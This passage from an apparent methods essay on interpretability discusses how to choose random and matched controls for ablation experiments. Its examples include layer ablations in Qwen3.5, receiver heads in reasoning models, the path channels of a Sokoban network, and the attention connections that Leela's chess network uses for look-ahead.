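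Position can also skew the comparison in the other direction. Borobia and colleagues also studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model in which six layers use standard attention and 18 use a substitute that needs less computation. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the six attention layers raised it from 7.6 to 625. Five random sets of six layers averaged 41,154, but one set accounted for nearly all of that average. That set included the first layer and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Removing the attention layers therefore did more harm than removing a typical random set, although the average over all five suggests the opposite. The first layer is not an attention layer, so the target set could never have included it, whereas a random six of 24 will include it one time in four. The fix is to leave the first layer out of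 the pool and draw far more than five sets.

Component type and share of computation matter for a similar reason. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) points out that an attention head in the models tested there outputs 128 numbers to the rest of the network, while a neuron in the smaller of them is one of 8,960 in its layer. Ten random neurons are therefore not a suitable control for ten heads. Layer ablations can also differ between models. Disabling a layer in Qwen3.5 also removes its feed-forward block, while disabling a pathway in Falcon leaves that block in place. Borobia and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the size of the two models' losses.

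Components of the same type can still differ in how strongly they affect later layers. Zeroing a head that writes large values disturbs the network more than zeroing one that writes small values, regardless of what either head computes. A researcher can choose controls with similar typical activity, or ablate every alternative and then adjust the losses for the size of each ablation.

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, did the latter, in an experiment that also shows the danger of relying on one control. It used a layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B inside a system that controls a simulated robot arm. One head in this layer had stood out earlier for copying words in English text. Ablating it cut the arm's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while ablating another head from the same layer cut it only to 46.7%. However, Bektursun had chosen the control head because it scored low on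 copying, and a single control can't give a p-value below 0.5. A sweep of all 32 heads in the layer ranked the target fourth, which gives p = 4/32, or 0.125. It still ranked fourth after adjusting for the size of each head's output weights, so weight size does not explain its high rank. The head matters more than most others in the layer, but it is not unique, although the comparison with a single control had suggested it was.

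Controls can also be matched too closely. If a researcher chooses controls that lower the puzzle score as much as the target does, the choice itself guarantees that the target won't show a larger effect. A second experiment by Mishra shows how much the choice of controls matters. Mishra looked for neurons that contribute specifically to written-out mathematical reasoning, scoring each neuron by its contribution to reasoning minus its contribution to comparable text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by this score raised the model's loss on reasoning text by 0.42. Ablating random groups raised it by at most 0.085, which makes the chosen neurons look very important. But ablating the top 1% by plain importance, without the subtraction, raised it by 0.70, and the chosen neurons look less important by that comparison. The order was the same when Mishra ablated 5% and 10%.

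Mishra concludes that the reasoning-specific neurons, as far as anyone can measure them, are largely the generally important ones. That may be right, but a component that carries look-ahead could be important because look-ahead is important, and controls matched on importance for the same puzzles would hide this. It is better to choose controls whose ablation does as much damage as the target's on easy puzzles, then test whether ablating the target does more damage on puzzles that need look-ahead.

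### Path channels in the Sokoban network

Random controls are awkward when the suspected components make up most of the network. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels of their Sokoban network into 59 path channels, which hold planned routes, and 37 others. Of the 37, eight hold the next action, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, and 21 have no clear meaning. They sorted the channels by what their activity looked like rather than by ablation losses, so the sorting didn't favour channels that happened to produce large losses.

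They then used what they call a single-step cache ablation. Before each new action, they zeroed the values that the chosen channels had carried over from the previous action, and the network recomputed those channels from the picture of the level and the other channels. A path channel could still hold newly computed values, but nothing stored earlier. This disrupts the network less than holding a channel at zero throughout, because the recomputed activity stays closer to what the later layers received in training. It also suits a test of look-ahead, since a network would need to remember a plan that spans many moves.

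| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |

The top and bottom rows aren't directly comparable, because 59 channels had their memory removed in one case and 37 in the other. At equal numbers, removing it from path channels still did about four times as much damage as removing it from the others, down from five and a half times, so the difference in number can't explain the result. Component type and method can't explain it either, since every channel is a grid of the same size and the researchers treated them all alike. The layers also match, though apparently not by design. According to the labels in the paper's appendix, the three layers contain 13, 12 and 12 of the other channels and 19, 20 and 20 of the path channels, so a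 random 37 path channels will usually have a similar spread.

The comparison does not control for how much each channel carries from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the other channels as storing mainly short-term information, so erasing their memory will do little harm, even though some of them are vital. By editing the four that spread the next action across the whole grid, the researchers could make the agent take a different action 99.7% of the time. The network can presumably recompute the next action at every step, so these channels still work after their memory is erased. The appendix also calls the 21 unlabelled channels "not very useful", which means that more than half of the control group may be close to idle, and ablating the target channels would easily do more damage than ablating idle ones.

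The experiment thus supports the claim that the information the path channels retain matters about four times as much as the information the other channels retain. This is narrower than the claim that the path channels themselves matter four times as much. We would expect this result if the path channels store a plan, but also if they store any other long-lasting information that helps the network play.

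Taufeeque and colleagues report no random draws from all 96 channels. They reversed the usual design by comparing random subsets of the target with the 37 channels outside it. Because there is only one such set of 37, the result is a difference between two figures, with no p-value and no distribution in which to place the target. The usual design would work badly at full size, however. With only 37 channels outside the target, a random set of 59 must share at least 22 with it and will share about 36 on average, so nearly every control would do serious damage. The researchers could avoid this by using smaller sets. They could ablate many random groups of ten path channels and many random groups of ten from the whole network, then compare the two distributions.

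Another gap is that the researchers did not sort the levels by whether they need planning. All three figures come from a single set of medium-difficulty levels. The researchers take the result as strong evidence that the path channels carry out most of the computation essential for long-term planning. That claim is too strong to rest on the ablation alone, because the levels the network stopped solving may not be the ones that require a long plan. Their experiments with editing the channels support the claim better.

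### Controls that changed the verdict

In several cases involving language models, random ablations changed what a result seemed to mean. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers a maths problem. Some of its attention heads, called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. Ablating 512 of these heads, about 27% of the model's heads, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. On its own, this suggests that the model can hardly reason without them.

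Bogdan and colleagues also ablated 512 control heads, taking the same number from each layer. Accuracy fell to 37.3%. Disabling that many heads in those layers should therefore account for about 27 of the 36 lost points, and only the remaining 10 or so can be attributed to receiver heads in particular. That remainder is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it stayed about as large when the researchers excluded answers that the model never finished. With 256 heads, the gap was only 4 points (48.8% against 52.7%), with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. With 128 heads, neither ablation lowered accuracy significantly.

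Even the 10-point difference may be inaccurate, because in a few late layers more than half of the heads were receiver heads, leaving too few others to serve as controls. In those layers the researchers used the heads with the lowest receiver scores, including some that were also in the target set. This overlap probably makes the difference too small, while choosing low scorers instead of random heads could make it too large. The p-value comes from a test across 32 maths problems, so it concerns whether the difference would hold for other problems. It doesn't measure how unusual the receiver heads are among all possible sets of 512, which is the kind of comparison made in Huang's experiment.

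Random controls can also show that a network has several fragile points. In an appendix, Mishra reports that ablating one target head out of 784 in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Mishra also ablated three heads chosen at random from the early layers. One ablation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, another raised it by 1.8, and the third lowered it by 45.4, so the mean drop of 14.9 points is not close to any of the three results. In a smaller model, ablating the target head lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, but none of three random heads lowered it by more than 3.2 points, so anyone who had tested only that model would have thought its critical head was unique.

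Mishra draws no conclusion from these ablations and asks for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, along with a check on whether the model still produces answers in the right format. That check could matter a great deal, since a 45-point drop from removing one head may reflect damage to the model's output rather than its reasoning. Ten draws would be too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. With 20 draws it is 0.048.

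The choice of which random ablations to compare against can by itself decide the result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four "circuits", sets of connections that earlier researchers had proposed as responsible for particular language tasks. For each circuit, they built 100 random ones of the same size by joining paths from the network's input to its output, rather than picking connections individually, so that the controls also resembled real circuits in structure. They then disabled each circuit and measured how far the model's output departed from normal. A proposed circuit passed if its probability of doing more damage than a random one was significantly above 90%, which required it to do more damage than at least 96 of the 100.

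All four circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. When they were drawn from the whole model, including the proposed circuit's own connections, one circuit failed, the one that completes the documentation of a Python function in a very small model. Shi and colleagues suggest that this can happen when every connection in a circuit is essential, because cutting a few then does as much damage as cutting them all, and a random circuit may happen to include a few. If that is why the circuit failed, the failure is hardly evidence against it. Drawing from outside the target tests whether the target matters more than the rest of the network, while drawing from the whole network tests whether ablating randomly chosen parts would do as much damage. A study should state which method it used, and ideally report both.

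When Shi and colleagues varied the size of the random circuits, they found that for two of the tasks, disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling the proposed circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activity with values from a slightly altered input, but not when they used zeros. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives a consistent run on the altered input, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activity from two conflicting inputs. With this kind of replacement, disabling more components doesn't always do more damage, so matching random circuits to the proposed circuit by size may not control for how much the ablation disrupts the model.

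The same control can also give different results in different models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) grouped attention heads by their apparent role in solving small logic problems, then ablated between 8 and 64 heads from each group. As controls, they ablated random heads from outside these groups. In two Qwen3 models, the targeted ablations reduced accuracy far more than the random ones. In Mistral-7B, both kinds of ablation reduced it sharply, so a large drop there is little evidence that the chosen heads have a special role. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all the accuracy it could lose after eight heads were ablated, and ablating more made no further difference.

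Once a score has fallen as far as it can, it can't be used to compare an ablation with its random controls. When Borobia and colleagues removed all 18 of the attention layers that use less compute from Qwen3.5-0.8B, its average score on five tests fell from about 48% to 20%. Removing 18 random layers also gave 20%, which is roughly what guessing would earn on these tests, so neither ablation could have lowered the score much further. Perplexity has no such limit, and it rose to about 268,000 with the targeted layers removed and to 1.7 million on average with random ones. When both scores are near the floor, the researcher should ablate fewer components or use a measure that can still get worse.

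### What a target proves by beating its controls

When ablating the target set causes a clearly larger loss on fresh cases than ablating many well-matched random sets, general weakening can't be the main reason for that loss. The network depends on these components more than on comparable ones. If the loss is no larger than in the controls, that is weaker evidence against the target set having a role in look-ahead, because look-ahead may be spread over most of the network.

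Beating the controls doesn't show why the target matters. Huang ranks causal claims on a ladder with five rungs: a component's activity correlates with the behaviour, a probe can decode relevant information from it, intervening on it has an effect, that effect is specific to the behaviour, and the component plays a known part in a mechanism. The comparison with random heads put the five copying heads on the third rung. They beat all 2,000 control draws on a task that requires only repeating a word and involves no planning. In a chess network, heads that work out which pieces are under attack could beat their controls just as easily.

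## Comparing with other connections in a chess network

Huang drew the control heads at random, either from the whole network or from the same layers. In Leela, controls can be matched more closely because every attention entry belongs to a known head and links two known squares. A researcher can cut one connection and compare the damage with that from cutting another connection in the same head, or a connection between the same two squares in a different head.

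Even a large effect from an ablation in Leela can mean very little without a comparison. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner described an ablation that failed such a comparison. A probe could predict one of Leela's future moves from the network's internal activity. Subtracting the activity the probe relied on often made Leela play badly, but random changes to the activity did about as much harm. The experiments that Jenner and colleagues published came out differently, and most of their value comes from the controls.

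### A line of play and the squares it uses

Each of their puzzles has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best continuation for both sides. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Both players' moves are counted, so the rook move is the third.

The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, without which White has lost a knight. A network that finds the knight move by looking ahead must therefore represent the rook move somewhere while computing its choice.

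Leela's last step calculates the score of a move from the numbers stored on two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores future moves in a similar way, so that information about the rook move would be stored on d4 or h4, the rook's starting and landing squares. h4 turned out to matter more. To influence the score of the knight move, the information has to reach one of the knight's squares, and they hypothesized that it goes to g6. We call g6 the first-move square and h4 the third-move square, and use the same names for the corresponding squares in other puzzles.

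If this hypothesis is right, the third-move square should matter a lot in the network's middle layers, the first-move square should become the more important of the two in later layers, and at least one attention head should carry information from one to the other.

### Patching one square at a time

To find out which squares matter, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the network's activity at one square in one layer with its activity from a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer works, and repeated this for every square in every layer.

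The altered board had to differ only slightly from the original, and Leela had to give the original winning move a probability below 10% on it. When Jenner and colleagues instead patched in activity from a randomly chosen puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so the experiment didn't single out any of them.

With the small changes, the results followed the predicted order. In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most. The third-move square became important in the middle layers, and the first-move square dominated in the late layers. In layer 10, patching the third-move square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

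For comparison, the researchers looked at the other squares in the same layer, leaving out the first-move square and the altered square, which are bound to matter because of how the network and the experiment work. In each puzzle, they took whichever of the remaining 61 squares did the most damage. These maximums averaged 0.55 over all the puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

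This control is demanding because it uses the square with the largest loss in each puzzle, chosen after seeing the results. Even if the losses from 61 squares differed only by random noise, the largest would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. The best line of play fixes the third-move square in advance, yet that square still did more than three times as much damage as the control.

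Jenner told Filan that simpler reasons are therefore unlikely to explain why these squares are important. The comparison does make it hard to argue that the third-move square is merely one of several busy squares Leela depends on. But the control doesn't show why the square is unusually important. A sceptic could still reply that the square where the decisive move lands is often critical already, before anyone has looked ahead.

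The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has little effect even when it differs from the first-move square. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much work, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look any worse. The second suggestion is plausible, since a sacrifice looks better if you forget that the opponent can respond well. In longer lines, Cruz likewise found no important direct role for the squares of the second and fourth moves. These results don't rule out look-ahead, but the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which Leela follows the whole line, predicts that these squares would matter.

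### Cutting a single connection

The patching results suggest that information moves from the third-move square to the first-move square around layer 12. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (layer 12, head 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 entries was the one that sets how much the first-move square takes in from the third-move square. If the largest entry fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

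The researchers then set this one entry to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. As a control, they zeroed the head's other 4,095 entries all at once, which did much less damage.

Comparing one entry with 4,095 departs from the previous section's rule that controls be of equal size, but zeroing one other entry chosen at random would be far too weak a control. The 64 weights with which a square takes in information add up to 1, so the average weight is only 1/64, or about 0.016. Zeroing a typical entry therefore changes almost nothing, and zeroing nearly any entry that the network uses would do more damage.

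The larger control is harder to beat because it gives general damage every chance to show itself. Suppose that the loss from a cut depends only on how much attention it removes:

loss = D(w)

where w is the total weight removed and D is any function that increases with w. The weights in the whole head add up to 64, one for each square. The target entry can hold at most 1 of this, and the other entries must hold at least 63. If D is increasing, the control has to do more damage than the target. The experiment found the opposite, so no function of this kind can explain the result, whatever its shape.

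An equal-sized control can't produce such a contradiction, because a difference in loss between two entries of similar weight might reflect ordinary variation between entries. The researcher would need many more controls to tell. Zeroing all 4,095 other entries covers every possible single-entry control in one ablation. Another entry could be as important as the target only if zeroing the rest somehow cancelled the effect of zeroing it.

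The effects of removing the control entries could cancel out, because removing some may help the network while removing others hurts it. A more serious weakness is that only 63 of the 4,095 control entries carry information into the first-move square. The other 4,032 feed other squares, late in the network, where few layers remain for them to affect the correct move. If the target entry accounts for, say, 0.9 of the first-move square's attention, the 63 others share the remaining 0.1. The control then removes nearly all of the head's attention overall, but only a tenth of the first-move square's.

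A second measurement reduces this worry. Leela's value head, a separate output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, takes input from all 64 squares, so every entry in L12H12 has a route to it. In the conference version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and got similar results. The only new finding was that a head in a later layer also mattered a great deal for the value estimate.

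Another control is to zero an entire head elsewhere in the network. Jenner told Filan that this had only a very small effect, even though it removes all 4,096 of that head's entries. A closer match is to cut the link between the same two squares in a different head. Cruz did this in two heads from the previous layer, L11H10 and L11H13, which had stood out when Cruz patched their outputs on some kinds of puzzle. The cut made little difference in either head, which suggests that the two squares aren't so sensitive that cutting any link between them ruins the move.

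Even so, the loss exceeds 1.5 in just over a tenth of the puzzles and is smaller or absent in the rest. Jenner told Filan that the effects in these experiments are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. The researchers looked at a number of these puzzles and thought they could explain the lack of effect, though Jenner added that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. The comparison also reverses in the minority of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square from the first move, which suggests that L12H12 has other functions there.

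### Cutting the links out of the third-move square

Looking ahead also requires working out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues examined attention patterns by eye and counted 78 of the piece-specific attention heads described earlier: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They left out the other pieces for practical reasons. For example, the network seems to handle queens mainly with the rook and bishop heads together. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could provide information about what a rook on h4 would attack.

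To test this, the researchers zeroed the entries that carry information out of the third-move square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the third move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they would cut every link out of h4 in all 29 rook heads except the link from h4 to d4, so that the network could still represent the move itself and lose only its consequences. This would cut 63 links in each head, or 1,827 in total. They used only puzzles in which the best line continues past the third move, since otherwise there might be nothing left to work out.

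The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The figure isn't comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this ablation removes many more entries, throughout the network.

Each of the two controls changes one feature of the cut. One still cuts the third-move square's links, but in the heads for other pieces, while the other uses the original heads and cuts the links out of a random square. Both had little effect.

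The control with the other pieces' heads is more informative. If the third-move square were important for some general reason, cutting its links in the knight and bishop heads should also do harm when a rook is about to move there. This control also appears to disable more heads than the target ablation. Assuming both of the other types were disabled at once, the control covers 49 heads for a rook move, compared with 29 for the target, and 56 compared with 22 for a knight move. As with L12H12, the larger ablation did less damage, which general weakening can't easily explain. What Leela needs from this square seems to be specific to the piece about to land there.

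A random square is a much weaker control, because most squares hardly matter. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at least half of the board is empty, and an empty corner may hold little information about what a rook could do. In the patching experiment, even the most damaging of the 61 other squares had an average effect of only 0.55 in layer 10, so a typical one must have had a smaller effect. A larger effect than the random-square control does show that the rook heads can lose some 1,800 entries without breaking down, which rules out one kind of general damage. It doesn't show that the third-move square matters more than other squares a good player would look at.

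In the example, a researcher could make a better comparison by cutting the rook heads' links out of e4, which the rook crosses on its way to h4, or out of a square where a rook already stands. They could also use the most damaging of all the other squares, as in the patching experiment.

A particularly useful control would be a square holding an enemy piece that plays no part in the best line. Many third moves are captures, and in those puzzles the rook heads may carry information about the piece now on the third-move square, as well as about what could happen there later. If cutting the links from the control square did equal damage, the drop in performance could come from losing information about the current board rather than from lost look-ahead.

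When Jenner and colleagues announced their results online, a reader objected that Leela may have memorised patterns that span several moves, and none of these controls addresses that possibility. For instance, Leela may have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the black king is trapped in the corner and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. Such a pattern would also depend on h4 and on how rooks move. Controls that vary the square, the head or the size of the cut can establish which connection matters, but a memorised pattern and a calculated line could easily use the same connection.

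### A stricter test on puzzles that Leela missed

Sandmann and colleagues repeated these experiments on a different set of puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They identified these puzzles by converting the activity at each layer into move probabilities. They also used the original Leela network, which takes in earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. The 2024 experiments used a version with extra training to ignore those earlier positions, so the replication suggests that the extra training did not create the effect.

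The effect of cutting the entry in L12H12 was again large in a minority of puzzles, with the log odds falling by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of all puzzles. In one forced mate, the cut reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, which divides the odds by about six.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the two cuts within each puzzle. In 61.6% of puzzles, cutting the single entry did more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together. This result seems weaker than the earlier one, but it counts every puzzle equally, including any in which both cuts did almost nothing and which did more damage is close to chance.

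To deal with that problem, they first decided whether look-ahead was present in each puzzle. They patched the third-move square and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell in the final output. They counted look-ahead as present if this fall was larger than the 95th percentile of the falls from patching a random square.

Because the threshold is the 95th percentile, only about 5% of random squares would pass this test. The third-move square passed in 85.9% of 5,597 puzzles. This threshold fixes much of the problem with using random squares as a control, since the third-move square has to beat nearly all of them instead of just the average one. A puzzle can still pass when another square on the same board mattered more. The criterion's name is also slightly too strong, because the measurement shows that the third-move square is important but not that Leela is calculating a future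 move there.

The researchers then took the 2,068 puzzles that met this criterion and had the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They cut the L12H12 entry and checked whether the correct move still ranked first at that layer. They compared this with cutting all the other entries, and with cutting only the other entry with the largest weight.

| Entries cut in L12H12 | Correct move lost first place | Excess of the target over this control | Log odds fell by more than 1 |
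|---|---|---|---|
| Third-move square to first-move square | 29.9% | | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others | 9.8% | 20.1 points | 1.6% |
| The most-attended other entry | 5.8% | 24.1 points | 1.4% |

Cutting the target entry displaced the correct move in about 618 puzzles, compared with 203 for cutting all the other entries and 120 for cutting the most-attended one. With this many puzzles, the sampling error on each percentage is about one point or less, so chance can't account for the gaps.

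The controls displaced some correct moves because the correct move was often only just ahead. Its median probability at this layer was 0.39. If the runner-up's probability is 0.36, their scores differ by ln(0.39/0.36), or about 0.08, and almost any disturbance could reverse their order. The last column of the table supports this explanation. The controls very rarely caused a large fall in log odds, and by that measure the target did about nine or ten times as much damage as either control, compared with three to five times when counting displaced moves.

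Close contests must have raised the figure for the target cut too. This cut displaced the correct move in 29.9% of puzzles but lowered its log odds by more than 1 in only 14.7%, so at least half of the displacements involved smaller falls. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole 29.9% to lost look-ahead, and the excess over the controls is a better guide. That excess means that in at least 20.1% of all puzzles, cutting the target displaced the correct move and cutting the other 4,095 entries didn't, however much the puzzles affected by each cut overlap.

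The most-attended other entry is the better match in size, because it is also a single entry with substantial weight. In the solved puzzles from 2024, the target was the head's largest entry only 29.8% of the time, so in most puzzles the largest other entry had more weight than the target. If the same is true here, the comparison favours the control. This control doesn't match the target's destination, since the most-attended entry may feed a square that has no bearing on the correct move. Cutting the strongest other entry that feeds the first-move square would match the destination too.

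The selection of puzzles could also have biased the result, because the researchers chose puzzles in which disturbing the third-move square mattered, then tested a connection that starts on that square. To see how much this contributed, Sandmann and colleagues dropped the presence criterion in a variant of the experiment that also cut the corresponding link in L13H3, a head that partly backs up L12H12. Among all 3,781 puzzles with the correct move in first place at the second-to-last layer, the two cuts displaced it in 32.2%, compared with 44.4% when the criterion applied. The control rate hardly changed, at 8.4% without the criterion and 7.5% with it. The selection thus made the effect larger but did not create it. It also seems to have picked out puzzles that depend on this particular route rather than puzzles in which any cut would have displaced the move.

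## Sorting test cases by whether they need look-ahead

The chess controls vary which connection the researcher cuts. To find a selective deficit, the researcher also needs two sets of puzzles, one that requires look-ahead and one that doesn't. They should label the puzzles before running the ablation, because someone who sorts them afterwards can usually find a category with a large loss by chance. The labels also shouldn't depend on the effect of the ablation or a similar intervention, or the two sets may show different losses because of how they were selected.

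A chess position needs look-ahead only in the sense that a player with limited knowledge couldn't solve it otherwise. A player with a large enough table of positions and best moves could play perfectly without looking ahead. Methods of labelling test cases differ mainly in how much knowledge they allow the player.

### Ways to label a case

One method is to keep the cases that a weaker network fails, as Guez and colleagues did with Sokoban levels. Their medium set contains levels that a small, one-layer version of their network failed in ten attempts when its memory was wiped before every action. Their hard set contains levels that a trained DRC(3,3) failed. A network without memory can't carry a plan from one action to the next, so it is a sensible stand-in for a player that doesn't plan far ahead.

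However, a weak player can fail for reasons unrelated to planning. *Physically Embedded Planning Problems* (2020) describes agents that played Sokoban in a physics simulation. In one version they never solved more than half of the levels, although the underlying puzzles were fairly simple, presumably because controlling a body was hard. The medium set has another drawback for studying memory. Erasing a network's memory makes the network resemble the player that failed these levels, so it may well fail them too, whether or not the memory held a plan.

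A second method is to run a greedy player, which takes whatever looks best after one step. *Physically Embedded Planning Problems* notes that greedy behaviour is often enough for simple levels, while harder ones need longer-term reasoning. In chess, a greedy player that counts pieces will reject any sacrifice. Labels made this way are easy to compute and understand, but they depend heavily on how the player judges the position after its one step. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that an earlier layer of Leela got right but its policy output got wrong. In 97.0% of them, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. A one-step player using that output would therefore avoid most of these mistakes, perhaps because the value output already draws on look-ahead inside the network.

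The researcher can also record how deep a chess engine has to search before it settles on the right move. The engine needs to be independent of Leela, because Leela's own engine uses the policy network to decide which moves to explore, and with a search budget of one position it plays the network's top move. The budget it needs to find the right move therefore measures how wrong the network's first guess was. An engine that works differently avoids this problem, but its nominal depth can mislead, because many engines follow captures further than other moves and have a good deal of chess knowledge in their evaluations.

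Search effort may also have little to do with how difficult a problem is for a network. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) solved Sokoban levels with A\*, a standard search algorithm, and counted the positions it examined. This count hardly correlated with the number of extra thinking steps their network needed.

Solution length did better, since levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps had longer shortest solutions on average. But a long solution may involve few decisions. Taufeeque and colleagues also built zig-zag levels, in which the player pushes boxes along a winding corridor with few choices to make. A version of the network adapted to larger grids solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed all the larger ones, however many thinking steps it was given. Sorting by length would class these levels as needing a great deal of look-ahead. Similarly, a chess puzzle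 with a long best line may begin with an obvious capture.

Sorting test cases by whether extra thinking time helps comes closer to sorting them by whether they need look-ahead. With six extra steps before its first action, the Sokoban network newly solved 6.87% of the medium levels but newly failed 2.23%. If extra steps also change some outcomes at random, equally often in both directions, about a third of the newly solved levels may not be evidence of planning.

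This method also misses levels that need planning. The network sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues give good evidence that it does so to gain computing time. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. If the network already takes the time it needs on a level, forced thinking won't help, and the researcher will wrongly label the level as needing no look-ahead.

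The last method is to design pairs of cases that differ only in whether a later step matters. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes Sokoban levels that could serve as a template. Each level has a short route and a long one, and the researchers tested whether editing the network's plan would make it take the long one. They drew 25 layouts of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels per type. Both routes solve the level, so these levels don't separate cases that need look-ahead from cases that don't, but pairs designed with the same care could.

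Designed pairs give the most control, but they take work to make and may look unlike anything in the network's training. Treating the levels as independent can also overstate the evidence. If a network treats all eight versions of a layout alike, 200 levels carry no more information than 25, and the true standard error is √8, or about 2.8, times the one calculated by assuming independence. Researchers should therefore resample whole layouts when computing confidence intervals.

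### The chess puzzle filter

Jenner and colleagues chose the first method. They began with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had extracted from human games, all with a best line of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A small network gives each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

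The last condition keeps the line forced, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move. About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, met all three conditions. The small network has 390,000 parameters, and Leela has about 280 times as many.

Lichess also rates its puzzles by how human players fare on them, but Jenner and colleagues preferred the small network because different puzzles may be hard for humans and for neural networks. They set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on their later experiments. Doing so could have selected the puzzles in which the expected effect was largest.

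Anyone who wants to rebuild the set needs to be careful with the thresholds. Cruz says the same puzzles passed limits of 5% for the small network's first move and 70% for the reply. Sandmann and colleagues reran the filter and got 23,601 puzzles, slightly more than the original number, possibly because they used the original version of Leela.

The first condition applies to every move the player makes, including the last. In the example from the previous section, White gives up a knight and then mates with the rook. For this puzzle to pass, the small network must give the rook move a probability of at most 10%, even after the knight is gone and the rook can mate immediately. A player that misses a mate in one lacks something more basic than the ability to see three moves ahead. The filter therefore selects positions that require look-ahead, but also positions that the small network plays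 badly for other reasons.

More importantly, the filter produces a set of hard puzzles but no matched set that needs no look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't need a matched set because they compared connections rather than puzzles. A researcher looking for a selective deficit does need one, and can't simply use the discarded puzzles. The filter discarded many because the small network solved them, but it discarded others because Leela failed or because the opponent had a real choice of reply. For example, the original filter would have excluded all 8,648 puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected because Leela's final output gets them wrong, yet they hardly belong with puzzles that need no look-ahead.

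The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Puzzles of this kind were thus about 5.5 times as likely to pass the filter as other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are especially hard for the small network, which makes sense because weak players tend to avoid losing pieces.

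This shift could make an ablation appear to damage look-ahead selectively when it doesn't. Suppose that ablating some component lowers the log odds by 0.5 when the squares coincide and by 0.05 when they differ, whether or not the puzzle needs look-ahead. The average loss is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.42 on the filtered puzzles, but only 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.05 = 0.26 on the unfiltered ones. The extra loss of 0.16 on the "look-ahead" puzzles is due entirely to their larger share of sacrifices. Comparing puzzles with the same arrangement of squares would remove this difference.

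### Results that depend on the category

The example is invented, but Leela's results do depend on whether the first two moves share a target square (the square where a piece lands). Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments separately for puzzles where the moves share one and puzzles where they don't. Most effects were weaker when the target squares differed but followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, the head that links the third-move square to the first-move square.

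When the target squares differ, cutting that one link does less damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries, the opposite of the overall result. Cutting the other entries also did more damage than in the full set, whereas every other ablation did less. This group has about 3,800 puzzles, so a small sample can't explain the reversal. The researchers also checked whether the head was instead sending information to the square of the opponent's reply, but cutting that link had an even smaller effect.

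Whether L12H12 is specific to look-ahead depends on which puzzles count as needing it. If all 22,500 count, the head passes, because five in six of them share a square. If a researcher had kept only puzzles without a capture on the first-move square, perhaps to avoid obvious sacrifices, the head would have failed.

Cruz divided the puzzles more finely, labelling each by the squares where successive moves land. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. In set 112, for example, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands on a different one.

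| Set | What happens | Heads that matter most when patched |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | The reply lands on the first-move square, and the third move elsewhere | L12H12, with a loss of 0.73 in log odds |
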